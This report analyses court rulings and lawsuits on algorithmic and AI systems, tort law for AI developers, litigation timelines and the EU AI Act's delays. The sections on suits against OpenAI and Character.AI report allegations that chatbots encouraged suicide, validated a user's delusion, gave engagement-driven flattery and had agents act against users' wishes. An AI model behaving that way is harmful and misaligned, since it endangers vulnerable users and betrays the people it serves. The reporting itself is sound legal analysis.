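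A ruling on disparate impact would require comparing how older and younger applicants fared, which nobody has yet been able to do. According to Workday, the applicants' expert did not analyze age because the company's data contain no ages. The ages of the people who joined the case are known, but all of them are over 40, so their records alone can't show whether younger applicants did better. Workday instead compares employers, noting that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. That is weak evidence either way, because most job applications end in rejection or silence whatever software the employer uses.

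### How many rulings reached the technology

| Case | Technical choice in dispute | What the court could see | Holding | First use to ruling | Afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016) | Data and testing behind Idaho's care budgets | Records, staff testimony, two opposing experts | Formula too unreliable; state must improve and test it | Almost 5 years after the 2011 cuts | No replacement by January 2026 |
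| *Ledgerwood* (2018 trial ruling) | Tiers and weights in Arkansas's care formula | The formula and officials' testimony | Public notice was inadequate | 2 years, 4 months | State reissued the method, then replaced it |
| *Houston Federation of Teachers* (2017) | Model that rated teachers | Scores, but no way to reproduce them | Claim that teachers could not check their scores may go to trial | About 6 years | Settlement limited use of the scores |
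| *State v. Loomis* (2016) | Secret weights; no local validation | Answers and scores, but not the weights | Judges may consider the score, with limits and a warning | About 4 years | US Supreme Court declined the case |
| *Cahoo* (2019) and *Bauserman* (2022) | Averaging of earnings to detect fraud | Mainly the claimants' allegations | Claims over missing notice and hearings may proceed | Over 5 and almost 9 years | $20 million settlement in *Bauserman* |
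| *Ewert v. Canada* (2018) | Risk tools not validated for Indigenous prisoners | Research and expert testimony | Prison service must take reasonable steps to check accuracy | 18 years after the service knew of concerns | Court left the research to the prison service |
| *Bridges* (2020) | Face recognition not tested for bias | Police alert figures, but not the training data | Police must check for bias; rules left too much discretion | About 3 years | Independent test published in 2023 |
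| SyRI (2020) | Indicators of fraud risk | Neither the model nor its indicators | Law violated the right to private life | Over 5 years after the law took effect | Government did not appeal |
| *SCHUFA* (2023) | Use of a credit score as the deciding factor | A general description of scoring | Producing a score can itself be an automated decision | Scoring long predated the case | EU court built on it in 2025 |
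| *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) | How to explain a credit score | A dispute over what the agency had to reveal | Agency must explain how it used the person's data | Scoring long predated the case | National court must apply the ruling |
| *Mobley v. Workday* (pending) | Features that match applicants to jobs | Hiring data without ages | None on the software | None yet | Hearing on March 9, 2027 |

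Ten disputes produced a significant ruling, counting the Michigan suits as one and leaving out Workday. Three rulings rest mainly on notice or procedure (Arkansas, Michigan and *SCHUFA*). Four concern explanation (Houston, *Loomis*, SyRI and *Dun & Bradstreet*), though the person seeking an explanation lost in *Loomis*. Three deal with validation or data quality (*K.W.*, *Ewert* and *Bridges*). Some fit more than one group. In *K.W.*, for example, Judge Winmill also ordered Idaho to give people clearer reasons.

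Three of the ten courts examined the technical choice, and only the Idaho judge found the tool itself unreliable. The Canadian and British courts found that nobody had checked the tools well enough. None of the courts set a maximum error rate, a minimum sample or a threshold. The ten cases were well known, not randomly sampled, so three in ten is not an estimate of how often courts examine the engineering.

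When courts avoided technical questions, they usually had an easier ground for deciding the case. A judge who can strike down a formula because of a defective notice doesn't need to hear statisticians argue about its weights. The cases don't suggest that judges avoided these questions because they couldn't understand them. Winmill followed a dispute about missing data, and the judges in *Bridges* understood why the number of false alerts means little without the number of people scanned.

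### Whether later courts reused the rulings

Courts in three countries have now ordered something like a duty to test a system on the people it affects, and such a duty would be a good candidate for a usable standard. But Winmill relied on the US Constitution, the Canadian judges on a prison statute, and the British judges on an equality law that covers public bodies. Courts in one country don't have to follow those in another, and none of these laws would ordinarily require a private company to test its product.

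The ruling in *K.W.* with the most authority concerns notice rather than testing. In 2015, a US federal appeals court upheld an order protecting participants from cuts without proper notice, as Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015) summarizes. That ruling binds federal trial courts in nine western states. Winmill's finding about the data came from a trial court, and no appeals court reviewed it because the case settled.

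American courts have been much more consistent about requiring notice and hearings, but that standard is older than the software. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing before the government cuts off someone's welfare benefits, and the courts in the Idaho and *Elder* cases relied on that decision. The standard is general, and judges follow it. A developer can build it into a system by delaying every cut until the person has received reasons and had time to appeal, but the standard doesn't give the developer a way to check whether the cut was correct.

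Courts have ruled differently on explanation and accuracy. A year after *Loomis*, a Kansas appeals court held that a man on probation was entitled to see his full risk assessment, but did not publish the opinion as precedent. In 2016, a New York judge threw out a teacher's growth rating as arbitrary after it fell from 14 points out of 20 to 1 in one year. He did not rule on the rating system as a whole because the state was already changing it. A year later, the judge in Houston rejected the direct challenge to accuracy. The New York teacher had sued under a state law against arbitrary decisions, which allowed closer review than the constitutional test used in Houston.

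The clearest example of one ruling building on another comes from the EU court. In *SCHUFA*, it decided when a score counts as a decision, and less than 15 months later it used that ruling to determine what a company must explain. Its interpretations bind courts in all 27 member countries, so lenders in Spain and Poland face the same requirement. Canada's Supreme Court has also decided two cases about the same prison service. In 2005, it overturned several prisoners' transfers to stricter prisons because officials had withheld the scoring table for a computerized security rating. In 2018, in *Ewert*, it added the duty to check whether tools are accurate. Both courts had a written law to interpret and the authority to settle its meaning nationally or across Europe, which no American court has for most claims against developers.

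### The cases someone could afford

Each of these rulings depended on someone being able to keep a lawsuit going for years. In Idaho, the claimants' lawyers had earned $400,234 in fees by early 2016, with another decade of work ahead, and were paid only because a civil rights law makes a losing state cover those fees. A union funded the Houston case, and a group of civil society organizations brought the Dutch one. People who lose public benefits usually cannot recover money from a US state, as *Medicaid Home-Based Care* explains, so a private lawyer working for a share of the damages has little reason to take their case.

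Few of the people facing benefit cuts in Arkansas reached a lawyer. About 4,000 of the 8,000 people in the program faced cuts under the formula, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*. Around 100 of them, or one in forty, went to Legal Aid in a year. In Idaho, people who tried to appeal without a lawyer struggled. Almost 39 percent of participants had no legal guardian, the state paid nobody to help them prepare an appeal, and one service coordinator said most of her clients could not read the notice. The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No* argues that the law on benefit cuts matters only when someone sues, and that the lawyer who won in Arkansas cannot keep up with similar systems across the country.

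These cases therefore overrepresent large, sudden losses that people noticed. Care recipients knew when an aide stopped coming, and workers in Michigan knew when the state took their tax refunds. A formula that has always given people with one diagnosis slightly too little would cause no sudden loss for them to notice.

Some of the strongest claims also end before a court rules on them. In August 2020, after campaigners sued, Britain's Home Office stopped using a tool that sorted visa applications partly by nationality. The campaigners had got what they wanted, so no judge decided whether the tool had been lawful or what the Home Office should have tested before using it.

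## Lawsuits over the design of AI products

Courts decided the Idaho, Canadian and British cases by applying duties that bind public bodies. A person injured by a company's chatbot or car usually has to sue for negligence or products liability instead. Either claim can require a judge or jury to decide whether the developer should have built the system differently, so these lawsuits are the most likely source of American case law on AI design.

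### Negligence and the people who build AI

A negligence claim requires duty, breach, causation and injury. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) explains how each would apply to the people who build AI systems.

Courts usually define duty broadly, as an obligation not to create unreasonable risks for others, so defendants seldom contest it. The main exception is for harm caused by someone else. A person ordinarily has no duty to prevent another's crime unless they have a special relationship with someone involved or did something that increased the danger. OpenAI relies on this exception in a Florida federal case in which a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have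 known the shooter's plans and had no duty to warn. The court's decision may depend on whether ChatGPT merely failed to stop the crime or made it more likely.

Breach means falling short of reasonable care. The test is objective, so a court would expect even an unpaid hobbyist to know what a careful AI developer knows, though not research that nobody has yet put into practice. Following the industry's usual practice is not always enough. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats without working radios missed the weather forecast and lost their barges in a storm they could have avoided. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the appeals court still held the owner liable, because an entire industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

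Judge Learned Hand, who wrote that opinion, later said that reasonable care requires a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss (B < P × L).

To prove causation, a plaintiff must show that the harm was a foreseeable result of the developer's carelessness. Choi doubts that developers can escape liability by arguing that an AI model is unpredictable, because releasing an unpredictable system without proper controls is itself a foreseeable danger. Developers have a better argument if someone else retrained the model and it now behaves very differently.

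A negligence claim usually requires physical harm or damage to property. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that this leaves some victims with no claim. If a careless developer releases an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer, the customer has lost only money, so ordinary negligence law gives no remedy against the developer. He proposes a duty to take care not to release agents that commit acts that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person committed them. New York's highest court took a similar step in 2023, when it let a fraud victim sue an investment bank for negligently supervising the employee responsible.

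### What makes a design defective

In products liability cases, courts evaluate the product instead of the people who made it. They use two main tests for a design defect. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if its risks outweigh its usefulness. Many courts also require proof of a reasonable alternative design, meaning a feasible one that would have reduced the harm at acceptable cost.

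The risk-utility test closely resembles Hand's comparison, and Choi observes that most of products liability law now relies on notions of reasonableness. But a claim under the risk-utility test can still have a different outcome from a negligence claim. In California, where many of the chatbot suits are pending, a plaintiff who shows that a product's design caused the injury can shift the burden of proof to the manufacturer, which must then show that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. If the experts on each side are equally convincing, the manufacturer loses, whereas the plaintiff would lose a negligence claim on the same evidence.

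### The value of a missing safeguard

Suppose 20 of a chatbot's users come to serious harm each year after discussing self-harm with it. The developer could add a safeguard that recognizes these conversations, blocks dangerous replies and puts the user in touch with someone who can help. The safeguard would cost $28 million a year, and the court values each serious harm at $10 million. (All the figures are invented.)

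If the safeguard would prevent 6 of the 20 harms, it would save $60 million a year, and a design without it looks defective. If it would prevent only 2, it would save $20 million, less than its $28 million cost, and leaving it out looks reasonable. The safeguard breaks even at 2.8 harms, or 14 percent of the total.

That percentage would be hard to measure directly. Even if the developer gave the safeguard to a random half of its users for a year, too few harms would occur. The unprotected half should have about 10 harms, and the protected half should have about 7 if the safeguard prevents 30 percent of harms, or 9 if it prevents 10 percent. Chance alone would typically move the gap between the two halves by about four, so the developer could not tell a good safeguard from a poor one this way.

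Experts would have to combine a test of the software with evidence about human behavior. Suppose both sides accept that the safeguard blocks 60 percent of the chatbot's dangerous replies. The plaintiff's expert testifies that such replies were decisive in half of the 20 harms, so the safeguard would prevent 6 of them (20 × 1/2 × 60 percent). The developer's expert thinks they were decisive in only one case in six, which gives 2. The safeguard is worth its cost if dangerous replies were decisive in more than about 23 percent of the harms, so the case depends on this disagreement about why people harm themselves. If the judge excludes the plaintiff's expert under the *Daubert* standard, the jury hears only the lower estimate.

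The choice of alternative design matters too. Suppose a basic version of the safeguard costs $5 million and prevents 4 harms.

| Design | Yearly cost | Harms prevented | Value of harms prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | $0 | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| Basic safeguard | $5 million | 4 | $40 million | $35 million |
| Full safeguard | $28 million | 6 | $60 million | $32 million |

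A developer with no safeguard would lose whether the court compared its product with the basic version or the full one. But a developer that already had the basic version would have to spend another $23 million to prevent two more harms totaling $20 million, so omitting the full version would be reasonable. A ruling that a chatbot "needs the full safeguard" would therefore mislead other developers unless the court also explained what the losing developer had already installed. The court would also have to count the value of any useful conversations the safeguard interrupts. If users valued those at $35 million a year, the full version would cost more than it saved.

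Even a plaintiff who proves that the design was defective may lose on causation. A safeguard that prevents 6 in 20 harms would have had only a 30 percent chance of protecting the average victim, and the law usually requires more than 50 percent. The plaintiff would need evidence that their own case was one of the six. Such evidence is easier to get for chatbots than for most products, because the transcript may show exactly what the user asked and how the chatbot replied.

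### What following an industry standard proves

Developers would prefer not to have a jury redo this calculation, and many hope that following a published technical standard will protect them. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) examined 107 cases in which American courts discussed industry standards for products such as ladders, forklifts and bicycle helmets. It found that compliance was "almost never conclusive" and that breaking a standard was rarely enough to prove liability. Courts used standards mainly as evidence, often to help decide whether an expert's method was reliable.

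How much a standard helps a party depends on what the party wants to prove. A federal appeals court let an expert use a standard to show that a more stable design for a machine had been feasible, even though the standard was published after the machine was made. But Mississippi's highest court held that an electrical standard published in 1975 could not by itself prove what the industry knew in 1974. On this reasoning, a standard for chatbot safeguards published in 2027 might help show that a safeguard was feasible in 2026, but not that developers knew at the time that they needed it.

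A standard may also be written for someone other than the defendant. Courts have often refused to judge manufacturers by federal workplace rules because those rules are written for employers. AI systems pass through several companies, so there will be many disputes over whom a standard covers. For example, a standard for hospitals that use a diagnostic model may do little to help a court judge the company that trained it.

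States disagree about whether jurors should hear evidence that a product met industry standards. In a 2023 case about a scaffold, Pennsylvania's highest court ruled that a manufacturer may not use such evidence to defend a design under the risk-utility test. It reasoned that compliance reflects the manufacturer's conduct and proves nothing about the product itself. An AI developer's safety certificate could therefore help its defense in one state and be inadmissible in another.

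Many AI standards would do little to settle a design dispute, even where courts admit them as evidence. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, sets requirements for how an organization manages AI risks. A developer could meet them and still leave out the self-harm safeguard, after considering it and documenting the reasons for omitting it. The plaintiff would then argue that the process had overlooked an obvious danger, and the jury would still have to compare costs and harms.

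Hurwitz and Lu's evidence has limits, which they mostly acknowledge. They found the cases through keyword searches of reported decisions, so their sample has the same gaps as other counts of judgments. They describe patterns without counting how often each occurred. They also gave ChatGPT their case summaries and outlines, asked it to look for further patterns, and had it draft the article's two main parts, which they then revised. They checked for invented material, but at least one error remains in a footnote citing *Estate of Hicks v. Church Insurance*, which merges the names of two cases that the article cites separately elsewhere. Their account of any particular case is therefore worth checking against the decision itself.

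Their main conclusion is better supported than those details because it matches the established rule. Under the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, a jury may consider a product's compliance with safety regulations but may still find the product defective. Some statutes give compliance more weight, and federal law occasionally blocks a claim altogether. Otherwise, following a standard improves a developer's chances in court but doesn't guarantee that it will win. Courts can therefore reject an outdated standard, but this makes standards a less dependable guide for engineers.

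### Is a chatbot a product?

Products liability applies only to products, and many AI systems look more like services because a company runs them on its own computers, charges a subscription and changes them without any action by the customer. Ramakrishnan reports that no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product.

The best-known ruling on the question came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to a chatbot on the Character.AI app, died by suicide. She alleged that the company had failed to build in protection for minors. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed, and was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output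 was constitutionally protected speech.

The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and four related cases on undisclosed terms, so the court will not decide whether the app was defective or caused the death. Other judges may follow the court's ruling on what counts as a product, but they don't have to.

Two judges in California had already disagreed about products liability claims over social media. In October 2023, a state judge dismissed such claims over apps such as Instagram and TikTok, but let the plaintiffs continue with negligence. A month later, a federal judge handling similar cases let some products liability claims proceed. She examined the apps one feature at a time, asking whether each feature, such as a parental control, worked like part of a physical product. Her approach is more useful to engineers because it applies the legal question to individual features,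 which they can change.

Whether a chatbot is a product matters less if plaintiffs can sue for negligence anyway. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because products liability would not cover some harms from AI models, such as those that occur when a developer uses a dangerous model internally without selling it or fails to stop thieves from copying it. Classifying a chatbot as a product can still affect the burden of proof and, in Pennsylvania, the evidence that jurors hear.

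### The claims against OpenAI

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI rushed the model to market without enough safety testing. OpenAI denies responsibility, arguing that Adam evaded its safeguards and that ChatGPT directed him more than 100 times to seek help. Both accounts could be partly true, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline many times and still give dangerous replies later in the conversation. A court would then have to decide whether the safeguards were good enough and whether better ones would have saved him.

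Seven more suits against OpenAI followed on a single day in November 2025. A December suit claimed that ChatGPT had validated a man's delusion that his mother was plotting to kill him, after which he killed her. The advocacy group Tech Justice Law had helped file a dozen cases before October 2026, when it brought four more, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). One concerns a 15-year-old who died, and others allege damage to users' mental health (Tech Justice Law, 2026). California has placed many of these cases in a single coordinated proceeding, which should spare the state's courts from deciding the same questions repeatedly.

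State governments have also sued. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. The eight states use the same outside lawyers, and long passages of their complaints are identical. Florida had sued in June. Texas has also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under consumer protection law, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. At least ten state courts may therefore have to consider similar allegations, each under its own law.

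The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI advertised its products as safe when they were harmful, especially to children. As Bernard and Hendrix describe, the states also object to flattering replies that keep users engaged, inadequate testing before release, the collection of children's data, and AI agents that act against their users' wishes. Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests its agents.

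A claim of deception is easier to judge than a claim of bad design, because a court can compare what a company promised with what it did. Hurwitz and Lu describe a case in which a judge let an expert testify that a manufacturer had advertised compliance with a safety standard without testing for it. After a similar ruling against OpenAI, developers would know not to claim more than their tests support. They could easily comply, but they could do so by advertising less and leaving the product unchanged.

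### What juries have decided

A federal jury in Miami has decided a design claim about driving software. In 2019, a Tesla with Autopilot on ran through a T-intersection in Florida and hit a parked car while the driver was reaching for his dropped phone. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, who was standing nearby, and badly injured her boyfriend. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot for highways but let people use it on other roads, and that it did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla blamed the driver, who was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control.

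In August 2025, the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found that Tesla's car had a design defect and that the company had failed to give adequate warnings. It assigned Tesla a third of the blame, making the company's share of the compensation about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. In February 2026, the judge refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla had said it would appeal.

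The plaintiffs could point to an existing alternative design, because General Motors limited a comparable system to highways it had mapped. But the jury did not have to specify whether Tesla should have blocked Autopilot on other roads, monitored drivers more closely or done both. An engineer can guess that both changes would reduce the risk of liability, although neither is yet a legal requirement for other companies.

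The social media cases reached juries in March 2026. In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman identified as K.G.M. said that Instagram and YouTube were designed to be addictive and damaged her mental health as a child. Jurors found Meta and Google negligent and awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial. The judge in this state proceeding had dismissed the products liability claims, so the verdict shows that plaintiffs can win a case about software design without a court calling the software a product.

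The plaintiffs had to focus on design because a federal law, Section 230, protects online services from many claims over what their users post. Courts have increasingly allowed claims over features such as endless scrolling, which work the same way whatever the content. Choi notes that Section 230 may protect chatbot developers less, because the chatbot itself produces the text.

In New Mexico, another jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million under the state's consumer protection law, after the state accused it of misleading the public about children's safety on its platforms. Meta then settled with state attorneys general in August 2026. Bernard and Hendrix suggest the settlement may have encouraged states to pursue OpenAI, since many of the new claims resemble those against Meta.

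| Case | What a court or jury decided | What it left undecided |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Claims could proceed; the app's design could count as a product | Whether the app was defective or caused the death (settled) |
| *Raine* and other private suits against OpenAI | No finding that ChatGPT was defective | Duty, safety of the design and causation |
| State suits against OpenAI | No finding that OpenAI broke the law | Whether it misled consumers, and how far each state's law reaches |
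| *Benavides v. Tesla* | Defective design and inadequate warnings; Tesla one-third responsible | Which change to Autopilot would have been enough |
| K.G.M.'s case against Meta and Google | Both companies were negligent | Which features a careful company would remove |
| New Mexico's case against Meta | Meta violated consumer protection law | What a safe design would require |

### Changes that no court ordered

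Companies have sometimes changed their products long before a verdict. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, a month after the Raine family sued. A year after Garcia sued, Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Regulators and legislators were also pressuring both companies, so it is hard to know how much the lawsuits contributed.

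These changes came quickly and may have protected many children. But each company chose its own remedy, and no court has tested whether the remedies work. Teenagers can lie about their age, for instance, and parental controls help only those whose parents use them. Other developers don't have to adopt the changes.

A plaintiff might use a new safeguard as proof that the old design was defective. Federal evidence law generally forbids this to avoid punishing companies for improvements, but it allows the evidence if the company claims the safeguard was not feasible. California applies a similar ban to negligence claims but not to strict products liability claims. A California jury might therefore be more likely to hear about ChatGPT's parental controls if the court treats ChatGPT as a product.

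### Strict liability, malpractice or ordinary care

Some scholars think the courts should use a different test for AI. In *AI Malpractice*, Choi (2024) considers whether the law should treat AI developers like doctors. Jurors in a malpractice case decide whether the doctor departed from the accepted practices of the profession, rather than deciding for themselves what would have been reasonable. A practice can be acceptable even if many doctors reject it.

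Choi argues that courts should apply the malpractice test to an occupation only if its members must rely on judgment because the science is unsettled, that judgment carries a serious risk of harm, and society can't do without their services. AI developers probably meet the first two conditions. For example, they choose many of a neural network's initial settings by trial and error, without a theory that explains why some settings work better. But Choi did not think AI had become essential. He compared it to early air travel, when courts often made airlines pay for crashes regardless of fault, and recommended strict liability for the time being. Once AI becomes part of ordinary life, he would have courts use the malpractice test where experts disagree and ordinary reasonable care where they agree.

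The choice would make a large difference to the developer that left out the self-harm safeguard:

- Under strict liability, it pays for the harms its chatbot causes either way, so it installs the safeguard if it expects to save more than $28 million a year in claims.
- Under the malpractice test, it wins if a respectable group of developers also leaves the safeguard out, even if the safeguard would save $60 million a year.
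- Under ordinary negligence, a jury can find it careless even if every other developer does the same, as the court did with the tug owner.

Choi's case for strict liability has weakened since he made it. Ramakrishnan's more recent article describes AI systems working as programmers, researchers and customer-service agents, and it is getting harder to call such services dispensable. Choi also concedes in his essay on negligence that strict liability works less well if developers don't know how to prevent the harm at a reasonable cost, because it then penalizes them without producing better precautions.

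The malpractice test would probably produce standards fastest, since developers would have to testify about their practices. But it would let a small group of companies set the legal minimum through those practices. They might all leave out an expensive safeguard because none of their competitors had it. Ordinary negligence avoids this danger, though it leaves developers less certain about what a jury will expect.

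### Proving carelessness from a chatbot's behavior

Ramakrishnan defends ordinary negligence but wants to make it easier to prove. He proposes a malfunction doctrine for AI models that behave in a clearly unacceptable way, such as encouraging a user to commit suicide. The plaintiff could take the case to a jury without expert testimony or other evidence that the developer was careless. The jury could infer carelessness from the model's behavior, but would not have to. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had taken reasonable care.

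Courts already allow similar inferences. They do not expect a pedestrian hit by a barrel falling from a warehouse window to know what the workers upstairs were doing. Ramakrishnan thinks the case for this inference is especially strong with AI, because outsiders know so much less than the developer. Plaintiffs may also struggle to find independent experts, because many people who test advanced models used to work for the companies that make them, and they depend on those companies for access.

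The malfunction doctrine would set a clear goal for engineers, who could test how often a model encourages self-harm. But it would not specify an acceptable failure rate. With enough conversations, even a very careful developer's chatbot will sometimes give a terrible reply. The jury would see only that reply, so the developer would have a strong incentive to present its testing and safeguards, which could give later courts more information to use in their decisions.

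Ramakrishnan also believes that lawsuits can make AI more dangerous in some ways. A developer that studies its chatbot's effect on suicidal users may create the evidence that a plaintiff needs. In the safeguard example, a company that never investigates has no internal report showing that the safeguard would prevent six harms. Courts could draw unfavorable conclusions from its failure to investigate, but only if they noticed it. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could provide for extra damages when a developer failed to investigate or disclose the harm it caused.

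Shavell's concern about companies that can't pay for the harm they cause also applies here. A developer facing a judgment large enough to bankrupt it might even take greater risks, hoping to earn enough to survive. Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability law can fully solve these problems. In 2024, he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI and that detailed regulation might be premature. He now writes that highly dangerous capabilities are emerging. He says the law must require developers to investigate and reduce the risks before anyone is hurt, with independent experts or officials checking their work.

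## How long courts and rule-makers take

A court can act as soon as someone sues, while a rule has to pass through a legislature or an agency first. A fair comparison of their speed, though, measures the time from when a kind of system comes into wide use to when its makers have to follow a requirement. For chatbots, that period began in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Four years later, none of the leading American lawsuits over chatbot design has produced a ruling that other courts must follow.

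### From filing to a binding opinion

Federal civil cases that went to trial in the year to June 2026 took a median of 33.7 months to get there, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile* (2026). The median was 18.8 months in eastern Virginia, 29.9 in northern California and 73.3 in eastern California (U.S. Courts, 2026).

Only 0.4 percent of the federal civil cases closed in the year to September 2025 ended at trial (1,462 of 355,243), according to U.S. Courts' *Table C-5*, which leaves out prisoners' petitions and a few other categories. The Northern District of Florida closed 148,428 of these cases, nine of them at trial. Without that district, the share is 0.7 percent.

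An appeal typically adds about ten months to a case. U.S. Courts' *Table B-4* gives a median of 9.9 months from the notice of appeal to the decision, and 33.9 months from the first filing in the lower court to that decision. The 33.9-month figure is close to the median time to trial because most appeals come from cases that ended without a trial. A case that goes through both a trial and an appeal would take about 44 months if each stage took the median time, and longer if the judge needed time for motions after the verdict.

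Most appeals don't produce a precedent either. Federal appeals courts decided 24,318 appeals on the merits in the year to September 2025 and published opinions in 3,432 of them, or 14.1 percent, according to U.S. Courts' *Table B-12*. U.S. Courts reports that they closed 40,411 appeals in total, so about 8.5 percent of all closed appeals led to a published opinion. The number of precedential opinions was similar in the two previous years, at 3,325 in fiscal 2023 and 3,369 in fiscal 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Courts of Appeals*.

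The average probably understates the chance that a case with lawyers on both sides will produce a published opinion. *Is Unpublished Unequal* (2022) found that between 2008 and 2018, people who appealed with a lawyer were twelve times as likely to get a published opinion as people who appealed without one. If we assume that half of all appellants had no lawyer, the 14.1 percent average would imply about 26 percent for appellants with lawyers and 2 percent for the rest.

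### What 1,000 lawsuits would produce

Suppose people file 1,000 federal lawsuits over the design of AI products on January 1, 2027. The trial rate and the publication rate below come from the federal figures, and the other numbers are assumptions:

- 700 plaintiffs settle or drop their cases.
- Seven cases go to trial (0.7 percent), and judges end the other 293 earlier.
- Appeals courts decide the merits of an appeal in one in four of the 300 cases that did not settle, which makes 75 appeals.
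- They publish opinions in 14.1 percent of those appeals, or 10.6.
- One in five published opinions deals with the design itself. The others deal with questions such as whether the plaintiff sued in the right court or whether an app is a product.

On these assumptions, 1,000 lawsuits produce about two binding opinions on design. The settlement rate makes a large difference:

| Share of cases that settle | Appeals decided | Published opinions | Opinions on design | Opinions on design if courts publish 26 percent |
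|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 125 | 17.6 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 70 percent | 75 | 10.6 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| 90 percent | 25 | 3.5 | 0.7 | 1.3 |

Nearly all the precedent comes from cases that judges ended before trial. At the same rates, the seven trials in every 1,000 lawsuits lead to 1.75 appeals and about 0.25 published opinions, or one published opinion for every 4,000 lawsuits.

The stage at which a case is appealed affects what the precedent is about. If a judge dismisses a complaint at the start, the appeals court decides only whether the law allows such a claim. It sees evidence about the design only if the judge ended the case later, after the two sides had exchanged documents and expert reports. If the judge lets the claim continue, the developer usually can't appeal until the case is over. By then the two sides may have settled, as Character.AI and Megan Garcia did after 15 months.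 Early rulings in favor of injured people are therefore less likely to reach an appeals court than rulings against them.

If a judge dismissed one of the 1,000 cases after a year, an appeals court would typically rule around November 2028. A case that took the median time overall would end around November 2029, and one that went to trial would end around September 2030. Each appeals court opinion would bind only its own region, so two opinions on design would leave at least ten of the twelve regional circuits without a binding one.

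The example treats the lawsuits as separate, but courts often send similar cases to one judge, whose ruling may end hundreds of them at once. That could produce an important opinion sooner, but would leave later courts fewer chances to refine it. These figures also don't cover state courts, which are handling many of the suits against OpenAI.

The total delay also includes the time before anyone sues. Garcia sued almost two years after ChatGPT's release. A federal case filed that month would, if it took the median time, reach an appellate decision in August 2027, four years and nine months after the release.

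### Europe's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is an ambitious attempt to write rules for AI in advance. Its strictest requirements apply to systems it classifies as high-risk, such as hiring software and some AI in medical devices.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act |
| May 2023 | The Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for technical standards by April 2025 |
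| August 2024 | The Act enters into force, with the main high-risk duties due in August 2026 |
| 2025 | The Commission moves the deadline for the standards to August 2026 |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes to postpone the high-risk duties |
| July 2026 | The postponement becomes law; CEN and CENELEC adopt the first standard |
| December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software |
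| August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI built into regulated products |

The postponement took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the main duties would have begun (Cooley, 2026). It gave makers of stand-alone systems 16 more months and makers of AI for regulated products 12 more. The duties will now begin about six years and seven months after the proposal for stand-alone systems, and about seven years and three months after it for regulated products. Employers were already using hiring software in 2021, so the delay is even longer when measured from wide use.

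The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member countries that were slow to set up the authorities meant to enforce the Act. Smith, in *What happened*, says the standards were late because they were complex, the timetable was tight, the standards bodies had limited resources, and consensus was difficult to reach in an unusually large committee. These problems are common in writing detailed rules and would probably recur if other governments tried to write them.

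The standards bodies tried to speed up their work. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft could skip the final vote if its public consultation went well, with any comments left for the next version. This is a reasonable trade if engineers urgently need a first version, but they may have to follow a standard with some known faults.

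The first standard, on quality management, describes how a company should organize its work on AI systems, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). CEN and CENELEC adopted it on July 12, and the Commission gave it official status on October 14, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). A developer that follows the standard can now presume it meets the duties covered there. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) shows that the standard on risk management was still a draft in May.

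The Act exempts types of high-risk system that are already on the market when the duties begin, until the developer significantly changes their design. A company could keep selling an old hiring model after December 2027 without meeting the new requirements. Developers who often rebuild their models would lose the exemption quickly, but regulators and courts will have to decide whether retraining a model on new data counts as a significant change.

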